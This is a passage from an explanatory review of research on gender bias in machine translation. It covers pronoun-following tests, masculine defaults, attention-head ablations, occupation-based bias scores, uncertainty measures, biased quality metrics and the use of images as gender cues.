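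All these models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are not a guide to the best current systems. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and TowerInstruct from 2024, and both have 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The version of NLLB-200 in the test has 600 million.

### Measuring the default separately

A low pair score doesn't show which gender a model would choose without a gendered pronoun to follow. The March 2026 study therefore also used a version of WinoMT with "they" in place of "he" and "she", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Either gender is acceptable in the translation. The study calls the split between masculine and feminine translations the model's "prior bias", and leaves out sentences in which the analyser found no gender.

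Llama 2 and TowerBase, the two models mentioned earlier, chose the masculine about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 75.2 per cent for TowerInstruct. This measure can miss stereotyping. About half of WinoMT's jobs are typically female, so a model that always followed the stereotype would score close to 50 per cent and seem to have no preference. The measure is most informative alongside a breakdown by job.

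TowerInstruct used the pronoun more and defaulted to the masculine less, so the study concluded that instruction tuning helps with both. Later results from the same team complicate this conclusion. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in four languages. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus are translation models built on Gemma 2, a general model from 2024. All three tested versions have 9 billion parameters.

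| Model | Italian pairs | Spanish pairs | French pairs | German pairs | Masculine share with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 81–87% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 46.5% | 73–78% |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 10.4% | 23.9% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 69–78% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 87.0% | 70.5% | 79.9% | 89–93% |

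TowerPlus was the best at following the pronoun, but it also had the strongest masculine default, stronger than that of the general model it came from. A high pair score therefore doesn't imply a balanced default, because a system can translate "she" correctly nearly every time and still use masculine forms for almost everyone when the pronoun is missing.

These errors also persist in widely used products. In July 2026, Manna and colleagues gave ChatGPT the earlier sentence about a male housekeeper, and the Italian translation still used the feminine *la governante*. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

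### How the pronoun affects the choice inside a model

The Tilburg researchers also looked for where in each model the pronoun influences the job title. These models contain many attention heads, small components that each assign weights adding up to one across the words of the text. A head that gives the pronoun a high weight while the model processes "housekeeper" can pass on the information that the housekeeper is a man.

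In the 2025 study, sentences were about 13 words long, so an attention head that weighted every word equally would give the pronoun a weight of about 0.08. OPUS-MT had a single head that stood out clearly, in an early layer. NLLB-200 and mBART each had at least two, in deeper layers, and also scored better on pairs. In OPUS-MT and mBART, feminine pronouns drew more concentrated attention than masculine ones. This comparison is limited because the researchers analysed only correct pairs, most of which were about typically female jobs, so "she" usually appeared with a job that already suggested a woman.

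The March 2026 study found that attention to the pronoun does not by itself lead to better translations. When Llama 2 wrote the title of a person whom the sentence calls "she", one attention head in the fifteenth of its 32 layers gave the pronoun an average weight of 0.11. The weight was higher in TowerBase, at 0.17, but TowerBase did slightly worse than Llama 2 on pairs. TowerInstruct had a weight of 0.19 and was the only one of the three with clearly better translations. The heads were selective, giving the pronoun a weight of 0.04 or less when the models wrote the title of the other person in the sentence.

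To test for cause and effect, Manna and colleagues switched off the attention heads that gave most weight to the pronoun and checked which article the model then preferred, such as *il* or *la* in Italian. They used only sentences that the model had translated correctly. With 4 of its 1,024 heads off, TowerInstruct switched to the masculine in 74.3 per cent of the sentences about women, but to the feminine in only 9.5 per cent of those about men. In TowerPlus, with 7 of 672 heads off, the figures were 27.2 and 0.6 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

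These models seem to need information from the pronoun to write a feminine form, but not a masculine one. The researchers chose the heads by their direct attention to the pronoun, so they may have missed less direct paths for information from the pronoun, including some that carry masculine cues. Such paths could explain why TowerPlus, which follows pronouns best, lost the least.

### A high score can hide an error about the other person

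WinoMT checks the gender of only one of the two people in each sentence. A system that translates both the developer and the designer as women whenever the sentence contains "she" gets full marks, even though the designer's gender is unknown. *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020) reports that this happens in practice.

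In one study, extra training on 388 simple sentences such as "the trainer finished her work" raised accuracy on WinoMT from 60.1 to 82.3 per cent in German and from 49.6 to 66.3 per cent in Spanish. But the share of sentences in which the systems also gave the pronoun's gender to the other person, to whom the pronoun did not refer, rose by 27.4 percentage points in German and 29.7 in Spanish. The systems gave that gender to the other person more often than to the person the pronoun referred to. The training sentences were each about one person, and the systems had learned to apply the pronoun's gender to everyone in a sentence.

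Training on sentences in which two people of different genders each had a gender label largely solved this. The Spanish system then reached 80.6 per cent accuracy with almost no effect on the second person. But it also needed a gender label for the main person in each test sentence. When another model supplied those labels, accuracy fell to 77.7 per cent and the effect on the second person rose to 6.4 points.

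Minimal pair accuracy has the same limitation, since a system that applies the pronoun's gender to both people gets every pair right. The Llama-based models' low attention to the pronoun when translating the second person suggests that they don't do this, but only counting the genders they give the second person would confirm it.

### Is the pronoun too hard to interpret?

Some WinoMT sentences require world knowledge to work out whom the pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician. If the sentence ends "because he had good credentials", "he" is probably the secretary. People agree on about 95 per cent of such sentences, but a system might link the pronoun to the wrong person and then translate consistently with that mistake. This would be a comprehension error, not necessarily gender bias.

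Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, used sentences with only one possible reading, such as "My nurse is a good father", so ambiguity cannot explain a wrong translation. Renduchintala and colleagues had used a few similar templates in their earlier study of faster decoding. The newer benchmark uses a small grammar to generate up to 1.8 million sentences and covers 20 target languages.

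Systems still make many mistakes on these sentences, which suggests that misread pronouns are not the main problem. The best of the four models, the 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M-100, got 74 per cent right in Portuguese, 73 per cent in German and 44 per cent in Urdu. In German, its accuracy for men was 13 points lower in typically female jobs than in typically male ones. For women, the drop from typically female to typically male jobs was 31 points. The drop was larger for women in all 20 languages, though in Hindi and Urdu the differences were tiny.

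The benchmark also includes invented jobs such as "plumbervist" and "farper", which can't have a gender stereotype from the training text. The model still did better when the person was a man. Accuracy was about the same whether the gender cue came before the job title, as in "He works as an engineer", or after it, as in "That engineer is my sister". This is surprising because a system writes from left to right, but the encoder reads the whole English sentence before the decoder starts to write, so word order may matter less than expected.

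### Errors in the measurement

The automatic scoring also makes mistakes. In the original study, native speakers checked 100 translations for each system and language, and the automatic label matched theirs 87 per cent of the time on average. The speakers agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time. Some words don't show gender. For example, French and Italian *l'* can precede a masculine or a feminine noun, and the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker are normally spelled the same.

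WinoMT counts a translation as wrong if the analyser can't find a gender. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, this happened with about 13 per cent of the Russian translations, so the Russian scores, all below 50 per cent, are probably too low. For Czech and Polish, the researchers listed the masculine and feminine forms of each job title and used the analyser only for words not on the lists. The resulting gender labels matched human judgements 96.3 per cent of the time in Czech and 98.8 per cent in Polish.

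In the English–Italian tests, the analyser found no gender in 9.4 per cent of Llama 2's translations and 12.8 per cent of TowerInstruct's. The March 2026 study's conclusions still held when it counted all of these translations as correct.

A language may also lack an established feminine form for some occupations. Kocmi and colleagues found 16 words in WinoMT, including "plumber" and "surgeon", whose Polish translations have no feminine form in a major dictionary. They accepted *pani* ("Mrs") before the masculine noun as a feminine translation, but systems still marked the women in these jobs correctly only 1.5 per cent of the time.

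### Natural text in place of templates

WinoMT's sentences are short, follow a few patterns and are nearly all about jobs. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledged that this artificiality might distort the results and that developers could easily tune a system to the test. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) instead uses sentences from Wikipedia, which professional translators put into eight languages.

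One part of MT-GenEval applies minimal pairs to natural text. Annotators rewrote each sentence for the other gender, so that "Many of her short stories have been broadcast" became "Many of his short stories have been broadcast", and a pair counts as correct only if both translations are right. The scoring script checks for words that appear only in the wrong-gender reference translation. This avoids word alignment, but it can miss a wrongly gendered synonym that isn't in the reference.

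A standard model of the researchers' own got 71.0 per cent of these pairs right in German, 63.0 per cent in French and 79.7 per cent in Russian. These scores are not directly comparable with those on WinoMT pairs, because the scoring is more lenient and each sentence refers to people of only one gender, so a system can't confuse two people.

Rewriting also brought in some human bias. One annotator turned "nurse" into "male nurse" for the masculine version, although the instructions ruled this out.

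Because the two versions of a sentence have the same content, Currey and colleagues could also compare overall translation quality. Across three commercial systems and eight languages, the masculine versions scored 9.6 BLEU points higher on average. Wrongly gendered words lower BLEU directly, but they don't explain the whole gap. In one German example from the researchers' own system, "I wanted my mother back" became "I took care of my mother", while the version with "father" stayed closer to the original. A German speaker who checked the sentences with the largest gaps found that most had real differences in passages unrelated to gender. WinoMT misses this kind of harm because it measures only accuracy on one noun.

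Another part of the set places the cue in an earlier sentence. "The librarian is then run over by a car" doesn't indicate the librarian's gender, but the sentence before it uses "he". Human judges rated the commercial systems between 50.5 and 61.3 per cent correct, close to guessing. The researchers' German system improved from 66.7 to 73.6 per cent after training on pairs of consecutive sentences, so systems can learn to use a cue from outside the sentence if they are trained on such cases.

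### Other source languages and other countries

English marks gender mainly on pronouns, so a test that starts from English mostly tests how a system handles pronouns. Kappl's German version has 288 sentences in which the noun itself shows the gender, as in *die Managerin*, "the female manager". This should be much easier, because the system only has to preserve that gender. But Google Translate turned *die Managerin* into the masculine *el gerente* in Spanish, and its accuracy ranged from 42.7 per cent in Russian to 66.8 per cent in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, did better in every language, with 55.4 per cent in Russian and 95.8 per cent in Spanish. One possible reason for Google Translate's weaker results is that it translates through English, which would remove the gender marking from the noun.

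Kappl also replaced the US occupation figures with German ones. Men hold 77 per cent of jobs in the category that includes managers, for example, so a female manager counts as anti-stereotypical. The German figures make ΔS more relevant to German society, although the categories are broad and one person assigned all the jobs to them.

Singh (2023), in *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted*, built a Hindi version with 704 sentences in which verbs, adjectives or postpositions show the gender. The translations are into English, so the script can simply look for "he" or "she", without alignment or a grammatical analyser. IndicTrans, an open translation model for Indian languages, scored 48.9 per cent, with a ΔG of 48.5 and a ΔS of −0.1. These scores are close to those of the imaginary system that always writes the masculine. The near-zero ΔS could also come from the labels, because Singh lacked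 suitable Indian statistics and had to use the US list of typically male and female jobs.

In a simpler set of Hindi sentences about a friend's job, two words mark the friend's gender. When the friend was female, Google Translate translated her as a woman in at least 97 per cent of sentences, and IndicTrans in fewer than 2 per cent. Yet IndicTrans had the best score of the four systems on a separate test with gender-neutral Hindi sentences. Systems can therefore rank very differently depending on whether the test sentences contain a gender cue.

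### People who are neither "he" nor "she"

Nearly all these tests cover only two genders. Kocmi and colleagues dropped WinoMT's 240 neutral sentences from their Czech and Polish tests because those languages have no neutral forms for the professions. Saunders and colleagues made a larger neutral set, with "they" in 1,826 sentences, but had to invent a placeholder article and noun ending for the translations because Spanish and German lack widely accepted neutral forms. Renduchintala and Williams left out neutral sentences because the systems handled them poorly. When they had "my parent is a doctor" translated into German, the result had a plural verb and a masculine singular noun.

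## How biased are translations when nothing in the text settles the gender?

When a sentence has no gender cue, masculine and feminine translations are both correct, so an accuracy score can't measure bias. Researchers instead measure how often a system chooses each gender across many sentences, or how much its translations of a single sentence vary. In studies of translation from English into languages such as Spanish, French and Greek, systems used masculine forms for between about two thirds and nearly all of the people in ambiguous sentences. The share depends on the system, the target language and the mix of occupations.

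In an early study of this kind, published in 2020, Prates, Avelar and Lamb put simple template sentences through Google Translate and counted the genders in the results. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue that templates and a single system are too narrow to support general conclusions, and their own test is much broader.

### Comparing the share of masculine forms with a standard

Their measure, GRAPE (short for "gender ratio probabilities"), compares the share of translations in one gender with a reference share:

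GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) ÷ reference share

Suppose a system translates 20 ambiguous texts about a pharmacist and makes the pharmacist a man in 18 of them, a masculine share of 0.9. Against an even split, the masculine score is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, so masculine forms are 80 per cent more common than the reference. If only 30 per cent of pharmacists are men, the score against the workforce is (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ 0.3 = 2. If 90 per cent are men, the score is zero. A score of −1 means the system never uses the gender being scored.

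The test set, GAMBIT-MT, has 9,805 short English texts covering all 436 occupations in ISCO-08, the international classification of jobs. The researchers first searched more than 250,000 real texts but found usable examples for only 43 of the occupations. So they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model, write the texts, and experts discarded any that were not fluent or revealed the person's gender.

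Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek. The table gives masculine scores relative to an even split and to the share of men in each country's workforce, taken from the EU Labour Force Survey. The masculine shares are calculated from the even-split scores and exclude translations that avoided gender, which made up less than 15 per cent on average.

| System | French: masculine share | Even split | Workforce | Greek: masculine share | Even split | Workforce |
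|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 97.5% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Google Translate | 96% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 98.5% | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 96% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 95.5% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 93.5% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| EuroLLM, 1.7 billion | 93% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 89% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion | 83% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 79% | 0.58 | 0.38 |

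Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the gender of each translated job title. Its accuracy on separate validation texts was 98.3 per cent in French and 99.5 per cent in Greek, but it had written those texts too. Human labels for a sample of the real translations would have been a more independent check. Still, labelling errors of a few per cent could not produce masculine shares above 90 per cent.

### Does the choice of standard change the verdict?

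For all occupations together, the choice of standard hardly matters. Judging from the scores, the reference is about 51 per cent men for France and 57 per cent for Greece, and nearly all the systems use masculine forms far more often than either figure. Real differences between men's and women's employment therefore can't explain the overall result.

For a single occupation, the direction of the measured bias can depend on the standard used. If 90 per cent of workers in a job are women and a system translates the job as feminine 60 per cent of the time, the system slightly favours the feminine compared with an even split. But its share of masculine translations is still four times the share of men in the job.

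Some translations fail by either standard. Most of the systems translated administrative secretaries as men in more than 80 per cent of the French translations, although more than 90 per cent of people in that job in France were women in 2023.

The systems also rarely varied their choice within an occupation. On average, they used a single gender in every translation for 293 of the 436 occupations, and were reasonably balanced, using each gender 30 to 70 per cent of the time, for only about 30. A system that always uses one gender for a mixed occupation cannot match its workforce, even if it picks the majority gender.

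To separate stereotypes from the masculine default, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues grouped occupations by how masculine or feminine people had rated them in a 1975 study. In French, Google Translate used masculine forms for about 98 per cent of people in stereotypically masculine jobs, 97 to 98 per cent in neutral jobs and 55 per cent in stereotypically feminine jobs. For Claude, the figures were about 98, 93 and 39 per cent. Both systems therefore used masculine forms nearly as often for jobs without a strong stereotype, such as visual artist and high school teacher, as for stereotypically masculine jobs, such as mining and house building.

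The researchers conclude that the systems follow stereotypes more closely than employment figures, but the evidence is weak. The correlation with stereotype ratings was higher in 11 of 12 comparisons and equal in the other, but the difference was usually less than 0.1, and the data covered only 59 groups of occupations. Stereotypes and employment also overlap heavily, which makes their effects hard to separate.

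### Smaller tests from English

A test with more jobs typical of women gives a lower share of masculine translations. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) uses sentences such as "The clever assistant finished the work" for 30 occupations, ten mostly female, ten mostly male and ten mixed. It pairs each occupation with 15 adjectives, some of which tend to occur with words for men and some with words for women. DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and the 9-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM translated the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch in early 2025, and the researchers labelled the results by hand.

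Across Greek, German and Spanish, GPT-4o used masculine forms in 76.7 per cent of sentences, Google Translate in 71.3, DeepL in 70.3 and EuroLLM in 65.7. EuroLLM's figure is lower partly because it mistranslated more often. Feminine forms were most common in German, at 17 per cent on average. There were no neutral translations in Greek and very few in German and Spanish.

These shares are well below the 96 to 98.5 per cent that Google Translate reached on GAMBIT-MT, and the choice of jobs explains much of the difference. In GENDEROUS, systems translated 87 to 93 per cent of people in mostly male and mixed jobs as men, whatever the adjective. Since the overall average was about 71 per cent, they must have done so for only around a third of people in mostly female jobs. An overall masculine share is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the occupations tested.

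Adjectives mattered only for the mostly female jobs, where "pleasant" and "shy" lowered the chance of a masculine translation. "Stable" seemed to lower it even more, but mainly because systems often translated the word as a building for horses, which counted as an error.

Dutch was the exception to the masculine pattern. Most Dutch job titles have no feminine form in common use, so a noun such as *assistent* can refer to anyone. The researchers counted a noun as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary labels it as usable for all genders, and by that standard 60 to 75 per cent of translations were neutral. GPT-4o labelled most of the same translations masculine. Its agreement with the human labels averaged 0.14 in Dutch and 0.69 in Spanish, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automatic labels can therefore be unreliable in a language where masculine and neutral nouns look the same.

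Dutch translations became less neutral when the English contained "their", as in "The assistant finished their work". DeepL made 70 per cent of these 30 sentences masculine, often by writing *zijn werk* ("his work"). It left 7 per cent neutral, compared with none for Google Translate and 70 per cent for GPT-4o. In German, and sometimes in Spanish, DeepL and Google Translate treated "their" as plural, so they translated a single firefighter as several firefighters.

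Unlike ordinary text, templates like these contain a gendered job title in almost every sentence. Rescigno and colleagues labelled more natural sentences, taken from TED talks. The English sentences referred to 1,023 people or groups, and nearly half had no matching gendered word in the Italian translations, mainly because Italian speakers drop pronouns. The masculine majority of more than six to one mentioned earlier covers only people whose gender was ambiguous in the English and marked in the Italian.

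TowerLLM was sometimes inconsistent about a person's gender. It translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *bravo* for "nice". The researchers ran it at a low temperature of 0.2, so its translations may have been more skewed toward one gender than its underlying probabilities.

### From genderless languages

*WinoMTeus*, the test set in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, is a Basque version of WinoMT. Basque has no separate words for "he" and "she", so the translation removes the gender cue that WinoMT relies on. It also makes many of the original sentences identical, leaving 1,827 distinct ones. Fifteen systems translated these into Spanish and 14 into French. Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the job titles from the translations, with 95.5 per cent accuracy in a manual check of 100 sentences. The researchers then compared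 the gender of the job titles with July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service.

Every system favoured masculine forms in both languages. The table shows some of the jobs with the largest masculine scores in Spanish. The last column gives the masculine share each score implies.

| Occupation | Women in the Basque workforce | Masculine GRAPE score | Implied masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|
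| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% |

Housekeepers have by far the highest score of the four occupations but the lowest share of masculine translations. GRAPE divides by the reference share of men, which is so low for housekeepers that even a moderate number of masculine translations produces a very high score. The scores therefore can't rank occupations by how often systems choose the masculine. The published figures may also contain small errors, since the Spanish score for cashiers is 6.9, slightly above the maximum of 6.6 for a job in which 13.2 per cent of workers are men.

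Systems seldom overused feminine forms. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently translated with mostly feminine forms, and the share of those forms exceeded the real share of women by just 18 per cent in Spanish and 16 per cent in French. A few higher feminine scores came from mistranslation. One model often translated *ertzain*, a Basque police officer, as *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force, which is grammatically feminine.

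The researchers also checked whether jobs with more women in the workforce got more feminine translations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly.

| System | Basque to Spanish | Basque to French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Latxa 3.1, 70 billion | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
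| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Even GPT-5's correlation in Spanish accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between jobs. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall share of masculine forms, so a system can rank jobs fairly well and still use far too many of them. Latxa is Llama with extra training for Basque, and that training nearly doubled its correlation in Spanish. The training may have added information about who does which job in the region, or it may simply have improved how the model processes the sentences.

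The newest general-purpose models in these studies are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, all from 2025. The published scores may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

When a genderless language is translated into English, only the pronoun needs a gender, but systems still default to the masculine. Zahraei and Emami's test set, *Translate With Care*, has 3,950 cases in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Each mentions a man and a woman, followed by a pronoun that could refer to either. In 1,593 of them, a stereotype might influence the choice. One of these, in Turkish, says that Sally and Adam are rivals and that *o* ("he" or "she") runs faster. Google Translate, GPT-4, mBART and SeamlessM4T all wrote "He runs faster".

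Every sentence names one man and one woman, so an even split is the natural standard and employment figures are irrelevant. The table covers the cases where stereotypes could influence the translation. The remaining translations had no pronoun, used "it" or were otherwise faulty.

| System | "He" | "She" | "They" | "One" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 75.3% | 19.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion | 67.5% | 27.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
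| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 60.2% | 22.3% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 57.4% | 27.3% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| mBART-50 | 51.1% | 38.9% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| NLLB-200, 600 million | 47.2% | 46.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The smaller NLLB model's apparent gender balance may be the result of guessing. When context pointed to one of the two people, it chose the right pronoun only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for GPT-4, partly because NLLB often left out half the sentence. GPT-4's score for neutrality is 2.5 per cent under the test's rule, which counts only "one" as neutral. Counting "they" as well raises the score to about 15 per cent, although some of those pronouns may refer to both people.

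A separate group of 790 ambiguous cases has no obvious stereotype, as when a duke and duchess are on tour and *hän* likes photography. "He" was still the most common choice, at 68.2 per cent for Google Translate and 49.9 for GPT-4. Google Translate's gap between "he" and "she" was 39 points, compared with 56 in the stereotype-prone cases. GPT-4's was 18 points, compared with 38. Most of Google Translate's gap therefore remained when there was no stereotype, but less than half of GPT-4's did. In sentences about leadership, Google Translate wrote "he" 84 per cent of the time and "she" 14. Even for traits that people associate with women, it wrote "he" 71 per cent of the time.

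Extra training can make a model less likely to default to a gendered pronoun. After training on similar cases in Turkish, Persian and Indonesian, mBART used a neutral pronoun in 93 per cent of the stereotype-prone test cases, up from 0.7 per cent. However, the pronoun was the stilted "one", and the model's scores on general text fell slightly.

### Does a system stay undecided?

Counts of final translations don't show how strongly a system prefers one gender. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026) therefore proposes two conditions for an unbiased system. The system should prefer the correct gender when the sentence gives one, and be more uncertain when it does not.

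They measure uncertainty by drawing 128 translations of the same sentence at random from the model's probabilities and calculating their entropy, a measure of variety. In its simplest form, the calculation uses only the shares of masculine and feminine translations:

Entropy = −(masculine share × log₂ masculine share + feminine share × log₂ feminine share)

An even split gives the maximum of 1, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.47. If all 128 translations are masculine, the value is 0. The researchers' main version instead scores how similar whole translated sentences are in meaning, so it captures gender on verbs and adjectives. This matters in Russian, where a masculine job title can appear with a feminine verb. Values in this version can exceed 1.

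An earlier version of the paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, applied this to WinoMT sentences with "he" or "she" and to the same sentences with "they" instead.

| Model and target language | Entropy with "he" or "she" | Entropy with "they" |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, Spanish | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| M2M100, Spanish | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| OPUS-MT, French | 1.79 | 1.43 |
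| M2M100, French | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| OPUS-MT, Ukrainian | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| M2M100, Ukrainian | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| OPUS-MT, Russian | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| M2M100, Russian | 1.83 | 2.29 |

In Spanish and French, the models were less certain when the sentence gave the gender than when it left the gender open, though they should have been more certain. The mechanic from the earlier example shows how this happens. With "they", all 128 of OPUS-MT's Spanish translations were masculine. With "she", which should have settled the gender, 43 were feminine and the rest masculine.

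The Ukrainian and Russian results suggest that these models treat men and women more evenly, but do not prove it. The models translate less accurately overall, and some of the extra variety may have nothing to do with gender, because the main measure also responds to other differences in meaning and "they" can be read as singular or plural.

Uncertainty can also reveal when a correction has gone too far. The researchers tested a version of OPUS-MT in which developers had altered the internal representations of job titles to remove their association with a gender. In Ukrainian, all 128 translations of the "she" sentence then had a feminine noun, up from 72. But so did all 128 translations of the "they" sentence, which had previously all been masculine. One fixed choice had replaced another. (The noun, *mekhanika*, is also the Ukrainian word for mechanics as a science, so some of these may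 be mistranslations.)

### Do automatic quality metrics prefer one gender?

Developers often judge translations with quality estimation metrics, programs that score a translation without a human reference. If these metrics score masculine forms higher, they can lead developers towards systems that produce more of them. In *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) tested ten such metrics on pairs of translations that were meant to differ only in the gender of the person whose job is mentioned. A fair metric should give both versions nearly the same score.

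The researchers extended the GAMBIT texts to three source languages, English, Finnish and Turkish, and 11 target languages. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the masculine and feminine versions. After they removed texts for which the two versions were identical in any language, 8,771 remained for each of the 33 language pairs. According to a newer Claude model's check of a tenth of the data, the two versions differed only in gender in at least 90 per cent of cases for every target language except Icelandic (87 per cent).

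All ten metrics scored the masculine and feminine versions differently, and the differences were statistically significant. They scored the masculine version higher for ships' engineers, plumbers and people who work with explosives, and tended to score the feminine version higher for fashion models, childcare workers and midwives. Averaged across metrics and expressed as a percentage of each metric's range of scores, the ten largest gaps in favour of the masculine were between 15.4 and 18.0 per cent, whereas the largest in favour of the feminine was 7.2 per cent.

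These percentages exaggerate the practical effect for some metrics because the researchers based them on the narrow range of scores they observed, not the full scale. The average gap was 104 per cent of that range for one metric, UvA-MT, and about 4 per cent, or 0.010 points, for COMETKiwi22. A gap as small as COMETKiwi22's matters mainly when two systems are otherwise close, but it can add up within a text. For every metric, the gap tended to be larger when more of the words changed with gender, though most of these correlations were weak.

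The metrics appeared more biased when the source was English than when it was Finnish or Turkish. For translations into Russian, for example, the average gap was 25.6 per cent from English and about 16 per cent from the other two. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that English, which has gendered pronouns, may carry stronger associations between jobs and gender. A simpler explanation is that UvA-MT, the metric with by far the largest gaps, scored only the translations from English, which would by itself raise the English average.

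## What can a picture add, and how is it fed to a translation system?

A picture can supply a gender cue that the text lacks. Professional translators use pictures this way, though gender is a small part of what they learn from them. Frank, Elliott and Specia (2018), in *Assessing multilingual multimodal image description*, studied 2,014 English photo descriptions that a professional had translated into German without seeing the photos. A second professional then checked each translation against the photo and the English, correcting errors but not style.

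The second translator changed 6.1 per cent of the translations in a set of 1,014 and 13.8 per cent in a set of 1,000. The researchers then sorted the corrections by cause.

| Reason for the correction | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| English word with more than one possible translation | 37.7% | 27.5% |
| Inaccurate or vague English description | 36.1% | 28.0% |
| Translation too literal | 11.5% | 10.0% |
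| Other translation error | 9.7% | 25.0% |
| Gender unmarked in English | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| Unclear which nouns a description applies to | 1.7% | 2.2% |

If each corrected sentence counts once, gender accounts for about 2 sentences in the first set and 10 in the second. One English sentence described a baseball player in black tagging another in white, without indicating either player's gender. The first translator, working only from the text, wrote the masculine *Baseballspieler* and *Spieler*. The second translator looked at the photograph and changed the nouns and their articles to the feminine, with *Baseballspielerin* and *Spielerin*.

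These figures understate how often the English text left gender unspecified, because no correction was needed when the first translator guessed correctly. But many photo descriptions start with "a man" or "a woman", so the text already states the gender. Such descriptions are therefore unlikely to show large benefits from pictures, at least for gender.

### Why quality scores barely change

The baseball correction changed 4 of the sentence's 13 German words. But corrections of all kinds changed only 2.2 per cent of the words in the second set and 1 per cent in the first. The German sentences average about 11 words. If all ten gender cases in the second set needed four changes each, a system that got every one right would differ from one that got every one wrong in about 40 words out of 11,000.

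Frank and colleagues scored the output of 18 systems from a 2016 translation competition against the corrected translations instead of the originals, using Meteor, an overlap measure similar to BLEU. The ranking stayed the same, and scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.1 points. Most fell slightly. The researchers think this is probably because the systems had learned biases, such as the masculine default, that the uncorrected translations partly shared. They advise against using such scores to judge translation with pictures and recommend test sets of ambiguous cases.

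A more sophisticated judge can also miss errors if it has only the text. Kimura and Suzuki (2026), in *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation*, planted 75 errors in the official English translation of a Japanese manga, each contradicting the drawings. In one, where a doctor looks at a patient's beard, they changed "His beard" to "My beard". The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. It detected 57.9 per cent of the errors from the text alone and 81.6 per cent when it also had the page. With a blank image instead of the page, it detected 52.0 per cent, so the gain came from the drawings.

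Two other models also detected more errors when given the page, by 5.9 and 13.6 percentage points. The planted errors covered tone and actions as well as speakers and referents, so these figures do not measure gender errors. But they show that a judge can overlook a wrong "his" or "my" when the dialogue reads well without the picture.

### Where text comes with a picture of the person

Multimodal machine translation uses another input, such as an image, to help translate a text. Most research on it uses photo captions. Other settings include comics, subtitled video and live interpreting. These mostly involve dialogue, which is more likely than a photo caption to leave out who someone is.

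Dialogue in Japanese comics has missing subjects, as mentioned earlier, and words that can become either "he" or "she" in English. Hinami, Ishiwatari and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Fully Automated Manga Translation*, built a system that takes information about the characters from the drawings. It first finds the panels on a page and works out their reading order. An image recognition program then labels each panel with tags from a fixed list of 512, including "one girl" and "one boy". The system places these tags before the panel's dialogue and translates all of the dialogue together.

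In one panel, the recognition program wrongly tagged the image "multiple girls", and the English translation had the wrong pronouns. The researchers then pasted a male face over the character's and ran the system again. The dialogue was the same, but the pronouns were now correct, so the system had taken the gender from the picture.

The tags did not improve the translations overall. Five bilingual readers gave the translated pages an average of 2.91 out of 5 with tags and 2.98 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Incorrect tags caused many of the errors in the tagged version. A tag also applies to a whole panel, so if a boy and a girl are both present, it doesn't indicate which one is speaking or which one the speaker means.

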